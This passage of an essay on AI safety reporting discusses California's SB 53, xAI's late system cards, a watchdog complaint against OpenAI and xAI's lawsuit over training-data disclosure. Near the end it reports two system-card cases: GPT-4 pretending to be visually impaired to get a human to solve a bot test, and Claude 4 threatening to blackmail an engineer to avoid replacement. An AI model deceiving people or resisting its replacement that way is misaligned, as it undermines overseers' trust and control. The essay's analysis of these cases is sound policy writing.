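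The law is weak in other respects. It prescribes no tests, and a company can satisfy the rule on outside evaluators by reporting that it used none. Lawmakers had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, that limit applies to each violation and only the attorney general can sue.

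SB 53 is a better explanation for Google's behavior than for xAI's. Google published its Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day in November 2025, seven weeks after California adopted the law, and it had good reason to prepare early. xAI published its cards promptly in the autumn of 2025, before the law took effect, but in 2026 it was late with the cards for both the Grok 4.20 beta and Grok 4.5.

This is consistent with xAI publishing promptly while the criticism was fresh and more slowly once rival researchers had moved on, but the amount of work each card required could also explain it. Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 were modest updates whose cards could reuse earlier work, while the Grok 4.20 card reported a new kind of audit that may have taken longer.

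### Complaints and enforcement

Both of xAI's delays in 2026 look like breaches of SB 53. The company would struggle to argue that the law doesn't cover it, because it declared its compliance in its December 2025 framework. A beta open to paying customers seems to count as a deployment, since the Assembly committee defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use. xAI might have published the required summary somewhere less visible, though.

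Even so, no enforcement action or complaint to the attorney general over a late or missing report appears to have become public by early December 2026.

In the best-known complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The group said the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

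OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that its tests suggested this one did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another sponsor of the law, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

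I think the Midas Project had the stronger argument. A company that writes its own rules can fix an ambiguity before a release, but OpenAI offered its clarification in the system card when it released the model. The case shows that critics can now base a legal accusation on a company's public promises, but not that the accusation works. No employee of a rival lab seems to have played a part in the case.

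California may go further. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for legislation that would set safety standards and give the state continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

On the same day, xAI was in a federal appeals court trying to block another California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The day after suing, xAI published the framework in which it declared compliance with SB 53.

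xAI makes two main arguments, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sets out. It says that the state is taking its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and that the state is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

The property argument depends on how much detail the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic somewhat weakened it, without criticising xAI, by posting short, general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would give away more. xAI weakened its position further in July 2026, when it published a summary of Grok 4.5's training data under EU rules. The EU form asks only for broad categories, though, so publishing that summary does not strictly contradict xAI's argument.

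xAI's free-speech argument could affect safety reports. American courts normally let governments require companies to disclose plain facts, but xAI wants a much stricter test for such requirements. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling in xAI's favour could undermine SB 53 and similar laws in Illinois and New York.

So far xAI is losing. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (order quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical in November and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The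 judges had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

The lawsuit shows how xAI behaves when disclosure seems to hurt its interests. xAI published a card after the July posts but went to court over training data disclosure, even though its main competitors had complied. If their compliance did not persuade xAI to disclose its training data, their employees' posts are unlikely to have persuaded it to publish safety information unless doing so would already have done it little harm.

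### Google and xAI compared

Google's critics in 2025 were outsiders, while xAI's included researchers at two rival labs. If criticism from peers is especially effective, xAI should have responded better than Google, but it did so only in that its first model card had far more on dangerous capabilities. Google promised a report sooner and published its first card after 22 days, against 42 for xAI. Google's later flagship models came with a card on launch day, while some of xAI's later cards were late.

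Google and xAI differed in more than who criticized them. Google had published safety reports before, had signed the White House commitments and has a large staff used to dealing with regulators. xAI had no habit of publishing such reports. Rival researchers also chose to criticize the company with the worst record, which was likely to respond worse anyway. The press and campaign groups were complaining about xAI as well.

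Pressure may not have sped up Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro at all. The model was the subject of a loud campaign, and its card came out after about three weeks. OpenAI took about as long to publish a card for its deep research tool, which attracted little criticism, so a single delay is weak evidence of the effect of pressure. Journalists also criticised OpenAI for not publishing a report for GPT-4.1, and it never published one.

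There are too few frontier labs to isolate the effect of peer criticism. A researcher would need to compare many releases by similar companies under the same laws, where rivals had complained about only some of the releases. Internal evidence from xAI would help more, such as a draft of the Grok 4 card from before 13 July or a message in which someone mentions Marks or Barak.

### Clinical trials and human rights

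Other fields have more cases. Many clinical trial sponsors must by law post results in a public registry within a year of finishing a trial, and since 2018 Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford has run websites that name the overdue ones. In a 2020 *Lancet* paper, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials due to report in the United States. About 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The rate had not improved since July 2018, and the government had not fined anyone.

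Reporting in Europe was similar but more uneven. Goldacre and colleagues found in the *BMJ* in 2018 that sponsors had reported results for about half of 7,274 trials. Companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, while other sponsors, mostly universities and hospitals, had done so for only 11%.

These figures carry over quite well to late system cards. In both cases an outsider can check whether a document exists, name whoever owes it and count how many days late it is, and both carry a legal duty with fines that nobody has yet had to pay. The figures suggest that naming late organisations, on its own, leaves many documents missing, but that large companies comply more readily than organisations without staff for the job. That is encouraging, since frontier labs have plenty of money.

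However, these compliance rates do not measure the websites' effect, because the rates might have been lower without the websites. News outlets also rarely cover a single overdue trial but do cover a missing card for a famous model, so each lab probably feels more pressure than each trial sponsor.

In *Sticks and Stones* (*International Organization*, 2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton compared how 145 countries behaved between 1975 and 2000 after campaign groups, the news media and the United Nations publicly criticized their human rights records. Governments often improved political rights afterwards, for example by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killings and torture, which sometimes increased. She suggested that some governments could not stop the violence, and that others used it to offset the political freedoms they had granted.

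The comparison with AI companies is loose, because a government that tortures its opponents is trying to keep power, while a lab that skips a report is mostly saving itself trouble. But in both cases, the target can fix what critics see and leave the rest alone. After July 2025 xAI published model cards, but the share of malicious tasks its models carried out in one test roughly doubled between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. Nothing suggests that xAI did one to offset the other, as some of the governments Hafner-Burton studied may have done. Still, critics who ask only for a document may get one without the models becoming any safer.

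### Does shaming punish openness?

A company that publishes a long card gives critics far more material than one that publishes nothing. If public criticism influences companies, it might lead them to disclose less.

There is good evidence for the first half of this. When the Assembly committee wanted examples of AI systems evading human control, it took two from system cards. In OpenAI's card for GPT-4, the model pretended to have impaired vision so that a human would solve a test designed to keep bots out. In Anthropic's card for Claude 4, the model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee took no examples from Grok because xAI had published so little. Nolan's July 2025 Fortune article about xAI's failure to publish also used an Anthropic study to illustrate the dangers. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI likewise depended on a rating that OpenAI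 had disclosed.

It is less clear that openness hurts companies much overall. The committee used the two cards to argue for a law covering every large developer, which Anthropic supported. Such a law removes some of the advantage of staying silent. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest grade and xAI an F. Critics also called xAI reckless because it had published nothing.

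According to the second half of the objection, companies will disclose less after an attack. Anthropic did not do so after its blackmail finding got a lot of attention in 2025. A year later, its card for Claude Fable 5 was more than twice as long and contained the paragraph on hidden limits that caused the next dispute. xAI did cut back, dropping its alignment audit after the Grok 4.20 card, which had reported some uncomfortable results. But hardly anyone had attacked xAI over those results, so fear of critics is a poor explanation. The company may have dropped the audit because it noticed that nobody was reading that closely.
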